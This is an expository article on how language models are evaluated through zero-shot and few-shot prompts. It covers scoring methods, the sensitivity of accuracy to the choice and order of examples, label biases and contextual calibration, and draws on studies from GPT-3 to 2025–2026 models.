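# Instability of in-context learning and the use of zero-shot prompting to evaluate language models on new tasks

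## How a language model is tested through a prompt

A language model is a statistical model that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers fit the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pre-training, and a model with no further training is called a pre-trained or base model. Most models that the public uses are instruction-tuned, meaning they have been trained further to follow written instructions. Both kinds generate text by repeatedly choosing a next token and appending it to the sequence.

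That procedure doesn't refer to tasks, so to test a model on, say, sentiment classification, an evaluator has to write the task as a text, called the prompt, whose natural continuation is the answer. Scores vary with how the evaluator writes the prompt, sometimes by a lot, so it helps to have names for its parts.

### Zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot

The usual terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights. It describes four settings that differ in how much task data they need. Fine-tuning needs the most. Developers train the model further on labelled examples of a single task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, which changes its weights. The other three settings don't change the weights. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a small number k of solved examples,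 followed by the test item, the question whose answer is scored. For GPT-3, k was usually between 10 and 100, the number of examples that fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. One-shot prompting gives one example and an instruction in plain language. Zero-shot prompting gives only the instruction. Brown and colleagues considered zero-shot the most convenient setting but also the most challenging, and in some cases "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know from an instruction alone what form the answer should take.

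Fine-tuning produces a different model that can then process any number of test items. Examples in a prompt leave the model unchanged, so they affect its answers only while they are in the prompt.

In-context learning here means doing a task by conditioning on examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Many authors use the term more widely. Brown and colleagues use it for prompts with an instruction, examples or both. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, divide in-context learning into few-shot and zero-shot kinds. The widest definition is probably that of Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), who argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that any task where earlier text improves later predictions elicits some in-context learning, even working out what a pronoun refers to. That definition is reasonable for studying where the ability comes from,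 but awkward for comparing prompts with and without examples, because it covers both. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the narrow usage. It ties in-context learning to demonstrations and remarks that zero-shot learning involves no learning in the traditional sense.

### One prompt, taken apart

Here is a four-shot prompt for classifying restaurant reviews:

```
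Decide whether each restaurant review is Positive or Negative.

Review: The soup came out cold.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: We stayed until they closed.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: Best dumplings on the street.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: They charged us twice.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Tiny portions, but I would cross town for that pie.
Sentiment:
```

The first line is the instruction. A few-shot prompt can omit this line and convey the instruction through its examples alone. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024) calls such an instruction an implicit directive. The next four reviews, each with its answer, are the examples. The pie review is the test item, and the text stops where its answer belongs.

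The examples here are in the order Negative, Positive, Positive, Negative. Four examples can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and a person would infer the same task from any of them.

The format is the template that turns a review and its answer into text. It includes the field names ("Review", "Sentiment"), the colon and space after each, the line break between the two fields, the blank line between cases, the capitalization, and the label words, "Positive" and "Negative", which stand for the two classes. An evaluator could instead have written "Text" and "Label", or used "good" and "bad". *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) describes two steps in building a prompt: a template turns each case into a line of text, and then the evaluator joins the lines. The format is set in the first step and the order in the second.

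The zero-shot version of this prompt keeps the instruction and the last two lines. It still has a format and label words.

Older papers sometimes use "prompt" for only part of this text. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that the GPT-3 paper's translation example uses "prompt" for only the word to be translated and "task description" for the instruction above it. "Prompt" now means the whole string.

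### Two ways to score an answer

The model outputs a list of probabilities at the end of that prompt, and the evaluator needs a rule for turning them into an answer.

Log-likelihood scoring fixes the possible answers in advance and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability. If a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.20 after the final "Sentiment:", the answer is Positive. The method ignores the remaining 0.50, which goes to other tokens, so a model can score well even if it is unlikely to write either word when generating text freely.

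An option may run over several tokens. For an option $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after a prompt $x$, the score is the sum

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used evaluation library scores an answer option. The library appends the option to the prompt, runs the model once over the combined text, and records the log-probability of each token in the option, given all the text before it.

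Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens favours short options, since every further token lowers the sum. A one-token option with probability 0.05 scores about −3.0, and a three-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.3 scores about −3.6, so the short option wins. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −3.0 and −1.2, and the long option wins. Evaluators therefore often divide by length, measured in tokens, characters or bytes. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, so that generally common phrases have no advantage. Brown and colleagues normalised by tokens on most multiple-choice tasks, but on three datasets they divided the option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", because this gave better results on their development set (labelled data kept apart from the test items).

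*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three formulations of a multiple-choice question. The cloze formulation shows the model only the question and scores the full text of each answer separately as a continuation. The multiple-choice formulation lists the answers under letters and scores the letters. A hybrid lists the answers without letters and scores their full text.

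The other way to score a model is to let it write a response and then extract the answer, usually with a text-matching program. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, instructs each model to reason as it likes but to put its final letter inside an answer tag. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, lets instruction-tuned models write up to 2,048 tokens and then scores the output by string matching. On the pie review, a reply of "Positive" is easy to score. "Mostly favourable, despite the portions" is arguably also right, but a program that searches for one of the two label words will miss it. Biderman and colleagues want evaluators to publish their extraction code and the models' outputs, because without them outsiders can hardly tell a wrong answer from a correct one in the wrong format.

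Evaluators usually score base models by comparing the probabilities of fixed answer options. A base model continues text, and on a web page the line after a question may be another question instead of an answer. Qian and colleagues note that such a model can have trouble inferring the intended task from a short prompt without examples. Comparing probabilities still yields a usable measurement when the model would have written something irrelevant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models after pre-training, similarly reports that log-likelihood scoring is more common in pre-training evaluation, where models lack the question-and-answer format, and that matching generated text is standard afterwards. *Global PIQA* uses both methods, scoring base models by the probability of each candidate solution and instruction-tuned models by what they write.

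Generating an answer is closer to how people use instruction-tuned models. It also lets the model write reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer, which is impossible when the test only compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" immediately after "Sentiment:". Several companies also do not release their models' token probabilities, which rules out log-likelihood scoring. *INCLUDE-2.0* gives this as a reason for scoring generated answers throughout, but notes that its results may then mix regional knowledge with skill at following instructions. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, instead ranks options by log-likelihood for models with public weights and uses generated text for closed ones, so a gap between an open and a closed model could partly be due to the different scoring rules.

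Log-likelihood scoring and generation both seem to depend on how well a model handles questions, so the difference between them is not simply that the first measures what a model knows and the second tests whether it can express it. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro et al., 2026) compared prompted answers with a measure that has no question format. This measure combined each question with each option in a plain declarative sentence and took the sentence to which the model gave the highest probability per token. Across 95 models, accuracy on this measure rose slowly with size, whereas the accuracy of prompted answers rose steeply. In a control on 51 of the models, ordinary log-likelihood scoring, with the options listed in the question, behaved like the prompted answers.

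### Accuracy as a function of its settings

All of this fits into one expression. Accuracy on a fixed collection of test items is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(m, E, \pi, f, s),$$

where $m$ is the model, $E$ the set of examples, $\pi$ their order, $f$ the format and $s$ the scoring rule. The instruction goes into $f$, following Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, who allow a format to include a description of the task. The rule $s$ takes in everything from the choice of options and normalisation to the extraction program. The notation extends that of Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, who write accuracy as a function of example set and order and then vary one while holding the other fixed.

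A published score is the value of this function at one point, or an average over a few points. Even with a single format, there are about 3.9 million ways to pick four examples from 100 labelled reviews and, counting order, about 94 million different prompts. In the zero-shot case, $E$ is empty and $\pi$ has nothing to act on, so the score depends only on $m$, $f$ and $s$.

Holding the order fixed while the examples change requires defining "the same order" for two different sets. Li and colleagues define it relative to a default order. For classification, they group the examples by label, put the labels in alphabetical order, and sort the examples alphabetically within each label. In the restaurant prompt, the soup and double-charge examples would come first, followed by the dumplings and late-evening examples. An order $\pi$ is a fixed rearrangement of the default positions, so it can be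 applied to any other set of the same size.

What a few-shot score measures also depends on whether the examples stay the same for every test item. Li and colleagues keep them fixed, so each run gives the accuracy of one particular prompt. Brown and colleagues drew examples at random for each test item when evaluating GPT-3, and Weber and colleagues also resample them for each query. Resampling gives an average over many example sets, which makes the score steadier but hides how much the scores of individual sets would have differed.

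### What "new task" can mean

A task may be new because nobody has run its test items before and there is no agreed prompt for them, or because it was absent from the model's training. A task can be new in the first sense but not the second. *Global PIQA* is new in the first sense, since more than 350 researchers built it by hand, and over half of the items in its main part refer to local foods, customs and the like. But the task itself, picking the sensible solution over a wrong one, comes from a 2020 English benchmark that developers still report results on. A model could have been trained on many examples of that task without having been trained on any of the new items.

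Showing that a task was absent from the training text is harder. Brown and colleagues devised tasks that they thought unlikely to occur directly in GPT-3's training text, such as unscrambling the letters of a word or using an unfamiliar word after reading its definition once. For standard benchmarks, they tried to remove overlapping passages from the training text, but a bug in the filter let some through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Outside evaluators of a commercial model generally lack the access to the training text that Brown and colleagues had.

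The role of the examples depends on which sense applies. If the task was in the training text, the examples may only indicate which familiar task the evaluator wants, and Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading for that reason. Lampinen and colleagues mention experiments in which models performed accurately even when the examples had random answers, which suggests that the model was often recovering a task from training. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recovers one from training. With the restaurant prompt, the model is almost certainly recovering the task, because web text is full of reviews with ratings attached, and the examples mainly show that the answer should be one of two capitalised words. If the evaluator cuts the instruction and swaps the labels, so that cold soup is "Positive"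 and good dumplings are "Negative", the examples become the only source of the rule.

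## How much accuracy changes with the choice and order of examples

Researchers isolate the effect of the examples by varying either the example set $E$ or the order $\pi$ while keeping the model, format and scoring rule fixed. On GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models, these changes could move accuracy by tens of percentage points. On the small and mid-sized models of 2024 and 2025, they usually move it by a few points, with some large exceptions.

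### Measurements on GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences split evenly between positive and negative. They gave each set to the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in all 24 orders. Reordering alone could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%, near the best results of the time. Order mattered as much as the choice of examples, and sometimes more. The variance stayed high even with 16 examples. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

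A gap between best and worst, like that 39-point one, tends to widen as the experimenter tries more orders, so standard deviations are easier to compare across studies. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* reports them for eleven classification tasks and six model sizes. Most of the models were tested on five example sets in 24 orders each, but the largest, GPT-3 175B, was tested on only two sets in 12 orders because of its cost. Scale nearly eliminated the variation on some tasks but not on others. On SST-2, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for GPT-3 2.7B and 0.6 for GPT-3 175B. On Subj, which involves telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the 175B model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

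On Subj, GPT-3 2.7B has a deviation of only 2.9 points, lower than the 175B model's. But its mean accuracy is 49.1% on a two-way task, so it was at chance in almost any order. A small deviation is desirable only if the accuracy is well above chance.

Adding examples raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 models, but the variation remained and sometimes grew. The study contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, where the deviation across random starts is typically below one point. The study's own deviations combine results from several example sets, so they don't separate the effect of order from that of selection.

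Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested whether every set of examples has an order that works well. They drew 30 random sequences of four examples for a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights. On each of four tasks, the best and worst sequences were more than 30 points apart, and on three tasks the worst scored below chance. On TREC, which has six types of question, one sequence scored 10.0%, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. They then used 100 labelled validation items to pick the best of the 24 possible orders for each set. Average accuracy rose by 8.1 points, but on AG News (news stories in four topics) accuracy with the chosen orders still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% across sets. Choosing an order on 100 items is imprecise, but not enough to explain a 47-point range, so some sets had no good order.

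In the same study, the accuracy of two small GPT-3 models, Ada and Babbage, varied more on AG News than on Amazon product reviews, a two-way sentiment task. Across five example sets, their deviations were 17.5 and 14.0 points on AG News, and 6.1 and 0.8 points on the Amazon reviews.

### Ten sets by ten orders

The most systematic recent measurement is from Li and colleagues (November 2025). They tested fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, plus GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, arranged each set in ten random orders, and tested all 100 resulting prompts on the same 500 items. Classification prompts had two examples per class, for a total of 8 to 28. Generation prompts, where the model writes out a solution, had eight.

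This gives a table of accuracies $a_{i,j}$, for set $i$ in order $j$. With $M$ sets and $P$ orders, the two sensitivities are

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{std}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,P}),$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \mathrm{std}(a_{1,j}, \dots, a_{M,j}),$$

and $r$ is selection sensitivity divided by order sensitivity. An $r$ above 1 means that changing the examples moves accuracy more than reordering them does.

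Here is an invented case with three sets and three orders, in percent:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Deviation along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70 | 74 | 78 | 4 |
| Set B | 80 | 82 | 84 | 2 |
| Set C | 75 | 78 | 81 | 3 |
| Deviation down the column | 5 | 4 | 3 | |

Order sensitivity is the mean of the row deviations, (4 + 2 + 3)/3 = 3 points. Selection sensitivity is the mean of the column deviations, (5 + 4 + 3)/3 = 4 points. The ratio $r$ is 4/3, or about 1.33.

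The two measures overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose Set A had scored 78, 74 and 70 instead. Every set would have the same three scores as before, and order sensitivity would still be 3, but selection sensitivity would rise to about 4.6. The reason is easier to see if each accuracy is a sum,

$$a_{i,j} = \mu + s_i + o_j + e_{i,j},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $s_i$ the general quality of a set, $o_j$ the general quality of an order, and $e_{i,j}$ whatever is peculiar to that set in that order. Scores along a row differ through $o$ and $e$, and scores down a column through $s$ and $e$. If $e$ is the largest part, $r$ will be close to 1 even when no set and no order is good in general.

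$r$ was close to 1. Averaged over all models and tasks, order sensitivity was 0.0197 and selection sensitivity was 0.0225, or about 2.0 and 2.3 points, a difference of 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that the two matter about equally, though it may be safer to say that the particular combination matters.

Even with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the best and worst of 24 orders will differ by nearly 8 points (about 3.9 standard deviations) if scores are roughly normal. That is still a fifth of the gap on SST-2 in 2021.

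The averages for individual models, in points, include these:

| Model | Order | Selection | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Larger models are usually steadier than smaller ones in the same family, as the Qwen rows show, but a single task can dominate a model's results. Llama 3 8B's place in the table is due to DBPedia, where its order sensitivity was 8.8 points and its selection sensitivity 13.2. Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model in the study, had an order sensitivity of 5.3 points and a selection sensitivity of 9.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but its order sensitivity averaged just under 1 point on its six other tasks.

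GPT-5 Nano, which Li and colleagues describe as seemingly the most order-sensitive model, ranks first only by the ratio. In absolute terms, Llama 3 8B and both DeepSeek Distill models varied more with order.

The balance between order and selection also differs by type of task. The average $r$ was 1.09 on the five classification tasks and 1.46 on the two generation tasks with reported sensitivities. Li and colleagues take this to mean that generation is relatively more sensitive to selection. In their figures for each dataset, most of the difference comes from order sensitivity, which averages 2.3 points for classification and 1.5 for generation, while selection sensitivity is about the same (2.5 and 2.2). Reordering classification examples also rearranges their labels, and models are biased towards labels in certain positions, which could explain the difference. But both generation tasks,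 GSM8K and MATH, involve mathematics problems, so the result may not extend to other kinds of generation.

### Sampling noise

A model that samples its words at random can get different scores from the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of a finite set of test items. Testing every prompt on the same 500 items removes much of the data noise from a comparison between prompts, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, but it does not reduce prediction noise.

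*Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of robustness to changes in the prompt, separates the parts with the law of total variance. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $D$, $P$ and $R$ stand for the test item, the prompt and the run. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D, P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D, P)\big].$$

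These terms are the difficulty of the items, the effect of the prompt, and the variation between runs of an identical prompt. Estimating the last term requires repeated runs. Without them, variation between runs is counted as part of the prompt's effect, so the estimate of that effect is only an upper bound.

Li and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor decoding settings, so their study does not separate prompt effects from sampling noise. This may not matter much for the open models, because an evaluator can set them to always take the most probable token, and the same prompt then gives almost the same answers every time. That setting is a temperature of 0, while at a temperature of 1 a model draws tokens according to its own probabilities. GPT-5 Nano accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user quotes in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread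 on OpenAI's developer forum. The model can also produce reasoning tokens before its answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* page, which creates more opportunities for random variation.

The size of the test limits how much noise there can be. If the model gets item $i$ right with probability $p_i$ on any one run, accuracy over $n$ items has a standard deviation between runs of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

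With 500 items, the noise is at most 2.2 points, and it is that large only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. If one item in five is like this and the results on the rest never change, the noise is 1.0 point.

GPT-5 Nano's order sensitivity was 6.1 points on DBPedia and 3.8 on AG News. Both are above the ceiling, so order affected its scores on those tasks. On GSM8K, MMLU and two tasks built from New York Times articles, its sensitivities to order and selection were nearly equal, at between 0.9 and 1.4 points. Noise alone would produce this result, because it adds the same amount to rows and columns. The MATH result, 2.2 points for order and 1.6 for selection, is ambiguous. The study therefore shows an order effect for GPT-5 Nano on two of the seven tasks, and its $r$ of 0.85 is weak evidence that order matters more than selection.

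Noise also pulls $r$ towards 1. If the true deviations were 0.5 for order and 1.0 for selection, $r$ would be 2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one point would raise the deviations to 1.12 and 1.41 and lower $r$ to 1.26. If Li and colleagues sampled from the open models too, noise explains some of the near-equality in their main result.

Log-likelihood scoring avoids this problem because it compares probabilities instead of sampling answers. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, used it to test five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights on inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tried ten random subsets of examples and reported 95% confidence intervals. At each model's best setting, the standard deviations calculated from these intervals range from about 0.2 points, for Gemma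 2 9B on the QNLI dataset, to nearly 6, for Llama 3.2 3B on SciTail, a set of science questions. They did not reorder any subset, so their figures reflect changes of examples without controlling for order. Their results show that small models' scores can vary by several points even without noise from sampling answers.

### Adding more examples

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) tested the common advice that accuracy levels off after four or eight examples. It used a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average over many possibilities by sampling some of them at random. Schoch and Ji drew 20 examples, shuffled them, and scored the prompt after adding each one. They repeated this for 20 shuffles of each of five draws, or 100 shuffles per model and dataset. The eight models came from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 families and had at most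 13 billion weights. All were released by 2023, so the results describe an older generation of models.

On average the advice held, and most of the improvement came within the first eight examples. But within individual shuffles, accuracy kept rising and falling all the way to 20 examples. Averaging across shuffles smoothed the curve, while somebody who runs one prompt gets the accuracy of a single shuffle.

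With a single example in the prompt, accuracy could be well above or well below the zero-shot score on nearly all of the models and datasets, depending on the example. Schoch and Ji also tried to pick out reliable examples by their average score across shuffles, using Llama 2 13B on QNLI. Both the six highest-scoring and the six lowest-scoring examples gave steadier results than random ones. But with two or more examples in the prompt, random choices were more accurate than the high-scoring set. Accuracy with the low-scoring set only stayed at the zero-shot level.

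Later small instruction-tuned models can also need many examples to perform well. In tests by Dikaios and colleagues, Phi-4-mini put everything in a single class when given one example from MNLI, a three-way inference dataset. It still did poorly with five examples, but with 15 it reached 81% accuracy, level with the much larger Gemma 2 9B.

Newer models can read hundreds of examples at once, which seems to reduce the effect of order in classification. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that shuffling the examples mattered less in very long prompts than in short ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), an applied study on detecting illicit promotion online, similarly reports that order in two-way classification mattered most with few examples and became marginal with more.

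One result appears to conflict with this. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, searched for good orders of fixed example sets with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Subj, the dataset on which GPT-3 175B still had trouble in 2021, the order they found beat the original order by 6 to 7 points on both models, and the gain was about as large with 32 examples as with four. On MR, another film-review task, the gain was always below 1 point. Part of the reason the gain on Subj didn't shrink may be that a search has far more orders to choose from with 32 examples (more than $10^{35}$) than with four (24). The best order it finds can therefore be much more accurate than a typical one, even if typical orders have become closer to each other in accuracy.

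On reasoning tasks, the order of examples seems to matter more as examples are added. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 examples and scored five random orders of the same examples. For the reasoning tasks, mathematics and a detective-story test, each example included a worked chain of thought. As the prompt grew, the deviation between orders stayed low on classification but rose on the reasoning tasks, both for Qwen2.5 14B, which answers directly, and for Qwen3 14B, which reasons before answering.

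A second round, with freshly drawn examples, makes the rise look less regular. These are the deviations in points across five orders:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Most examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90) |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128) |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128) |

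Qwen3 14B stays flat, and only Qwen2.5 14B rises at every step. A standard deviation estimated from five scores is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so none of these rows shows growth on its own. Chung and colleagues used the decoding settings that each model's provider recommends, which for reasoning models usually means sampling. On tests of roughly 500 problems, random variation from sampling could produce most of the Qwen3 figures. Adding classification examples tends to make order stop mattering, but these results indicate that adding worked solutions does not reliably do so. Order plainly still mattered for Llama 3.1 8B at 90 examples.

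The same study has the only figures here for a large commercial model, GPT-5.2. Chung and colleagues compared the original order of the examples with orders in which each example led smoothly into the next or the subject kept changing abruptly. They did not test random orders on this model. On geometry, accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 81.2% across four arrangements of 16 examples, and from 74.5% to 76.0% with 128 examples. On number theory, the range was just under 4 points with either number of examples. Order clearly affected GPT-5.2's accuracy in short prompts, but the effect did not grow with more examples in these tests.

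### The change since 2021

AG News and DBPedia appear both in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* and in the study by Li and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison of standard deviations, in points:

| Model | Measured | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.8B | 2021 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 2021 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2021 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 2021 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
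| Llama 3 1B | 2025 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2025 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2025 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2025 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The comparison is rough because the 2021 figures reflect changes in both the choice and order of examples, and come from prompts with fewer examples. Still, small models have clearly improved. GPT-3 2.7B had deviations above 10 points on four of its eleven tasks, whereas recent models of similar size mostly have deviations between 1 and 3 points.

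Recent models show much less progress when compared with GPT-3 175B, the largest model of 2021. Example order already changed its accuracy by less than 3 points on nine of the eleven tasks, though this was measured on few prompts. Recent models with a small fraction of its weights are now about as stable, but for some of them order still changes accuracy by 5 to 9 points on a task.

Little is known about how the leading models of late 2026 behave. None of these studies includes a Claude or Gemini model. Li and colleagues left out Claude and the full-size GPT-5 because of the cost, and Batorski and Swoboda tested no model larger than 8 billion weights. GPT-5.2 has been tested with only a handful of constructed example orders, on three tasks, and OpenAI now directs most new users of GPT-5 Nano to a later model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

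Newer models can still be sensitive to the order of material in a prompt. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many inputs to process together and moved the inputs with the majority label to the beginning, middle or end. Accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements for every model, and by around 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. But none of the inputs were solved examples, and the arrangements were deliberately extreme, so these figures don't show how much the order of examples would change either model's few-shot accuracy.

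## Why examples and their order shift a model's answers

Changing the examples in a prompt, or only their order, can shift how often a model gives each answer, whatever the test items are. Zhao and colleagues found this by counting GPT-3's answers as well as scoring them. Half the reviews in SST-2 are positive, so an accurate classifier should answer "Positive" about half the time, but with some prompts the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave the same answer to nearly nine in ten reviews. Zhao and colleagues attributed these shifts to three biases.

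### Three biases in GPT-3

Majority label bias means that a model tends to give whichever answer is most common among the examples. A one-shot prompt is the extreme case, because it contains only one label. On DBPedia, GPT-3 2.7B's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one because, according to Zhao and colleagues, the model often repeated the example's class. Always repeating it would give about 7% accuracy on 14 equally common classes, so the model must have done this only part of the time. A single example doesn't always reduce accuracy, since GPT-3 175B improved from 22.0% to 79.3%.

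The bias also affects tasks without a fixed set of labels. LAMA tests factual knowledge by having the model complete sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of GPT-3 2.7B's answers repeated one of the four answers shown, but only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, GPT-3 2.7B answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so recency can outweigh a three-to-one majority. Order mattered even with only two examples. The model scored 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one, but 51.3% when the same reviews were reversed. On LAMA, the model repeated the answers of the first two examples about 8 points too often, and those of the third and fourth 14.3 and 16.1 points too often.

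Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its pre-training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two classes are equally common in the dataset. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation across classes between a label word's frequency and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. This bias can't explain order effects by itself, since reordering examples doesn't change the label words. But it may push the model towards one answer before the examples add their own bias.

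The majority effect looks milder in somewhat later models. Weber and colleagues tested LLaMA and its instruction-tuned variant Alpaca, both from 2023, with two or five examples. Giving every example the same label reliably lowered the accuracy of the larger models. But balancing the labels, instead of drawing them at random, brought only a small, statistically insignificant gain.

### Contextual calibration

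If these biases push the model towards the same answer on every test item, an evaluator can measure the effect and remove it. To do this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test item with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". One of their prompts had two examples, a negative review and a positive one. With "N/A" as the input, GPT-3 should have given each label equal probability, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%.

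The correction starts from a standard way of adjusting a classifier's probabilities,

$$\hat{q} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the list of label probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, $W$ multiplies each of them by a weight, and $b$ adds a constant to each. The softmax function turns the results back into probabilities without changing which is largest. Normally one would fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled data, which a few-shot evaluator doesn't have. The empty input takes its place. Let $c_k$ be the probability of label $k$ after the empty input. Set $b$ to zero and require that the weighted scores $w_k c_k$ come out equal for all labels. The weights

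$$w_k = \frac{1}{c_k}$$

do this, since every score is then 1. For a real test item with label probabilities $p_k$, the corrected answer is the label with the largest $p_k / c_k$.

Suppose that GPT-3 gives a review 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative" with this prompt:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Review, before correction | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Review, after division | 0.971 | 1.047 |

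The prediction flips to "Negative". The review made "Positive" slightly less likely than "N/A" did, so on balance it counts as evidence for "Negative".

With two labels, the whole procedure amounts to moving a threshold. Writing $p$ and $c$ for the two probabilities of "Positive",

$$\frac{p}{c} > \frac{1-p}{1-c} \iff p > c.$$

The correction raises the probability threshold for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. It doesn't change which of two reviews has the higher probability of being positive.

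Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. The choice of empty input affects accuracy somewhat. On one-shot SST-2, the correction raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% with the word "the" and to 74.2% with "N/A".

Calibration sometimes raised accuracy by more than 20 points. With four examples from AG News, GPT-3 175B's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and its standard deviation across example sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On DBPedia, GPT-3 2.7B's one-shot accuracy rose from 25.9% to 61.6%, well above its calibrated zero-shot accuracy of 38.7%. The single example was therefore useful, but the model's bias towards that example's label had hidden the benefit.

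Dividing the model's probabilities by a few constants gives it no new information about the task, so the recovered accuracy must come from distinctions the model was already making. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68, instead of the usual 0.5, would have given 94% accuracy. GPT-3 was ranking those reviews well, but the usual threshold was too low.

### What remains after calibration

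*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* reports that most failing orders produced lopsided predictions, a problem that calibration should fix. Calibrating GPT-2 1.5B raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

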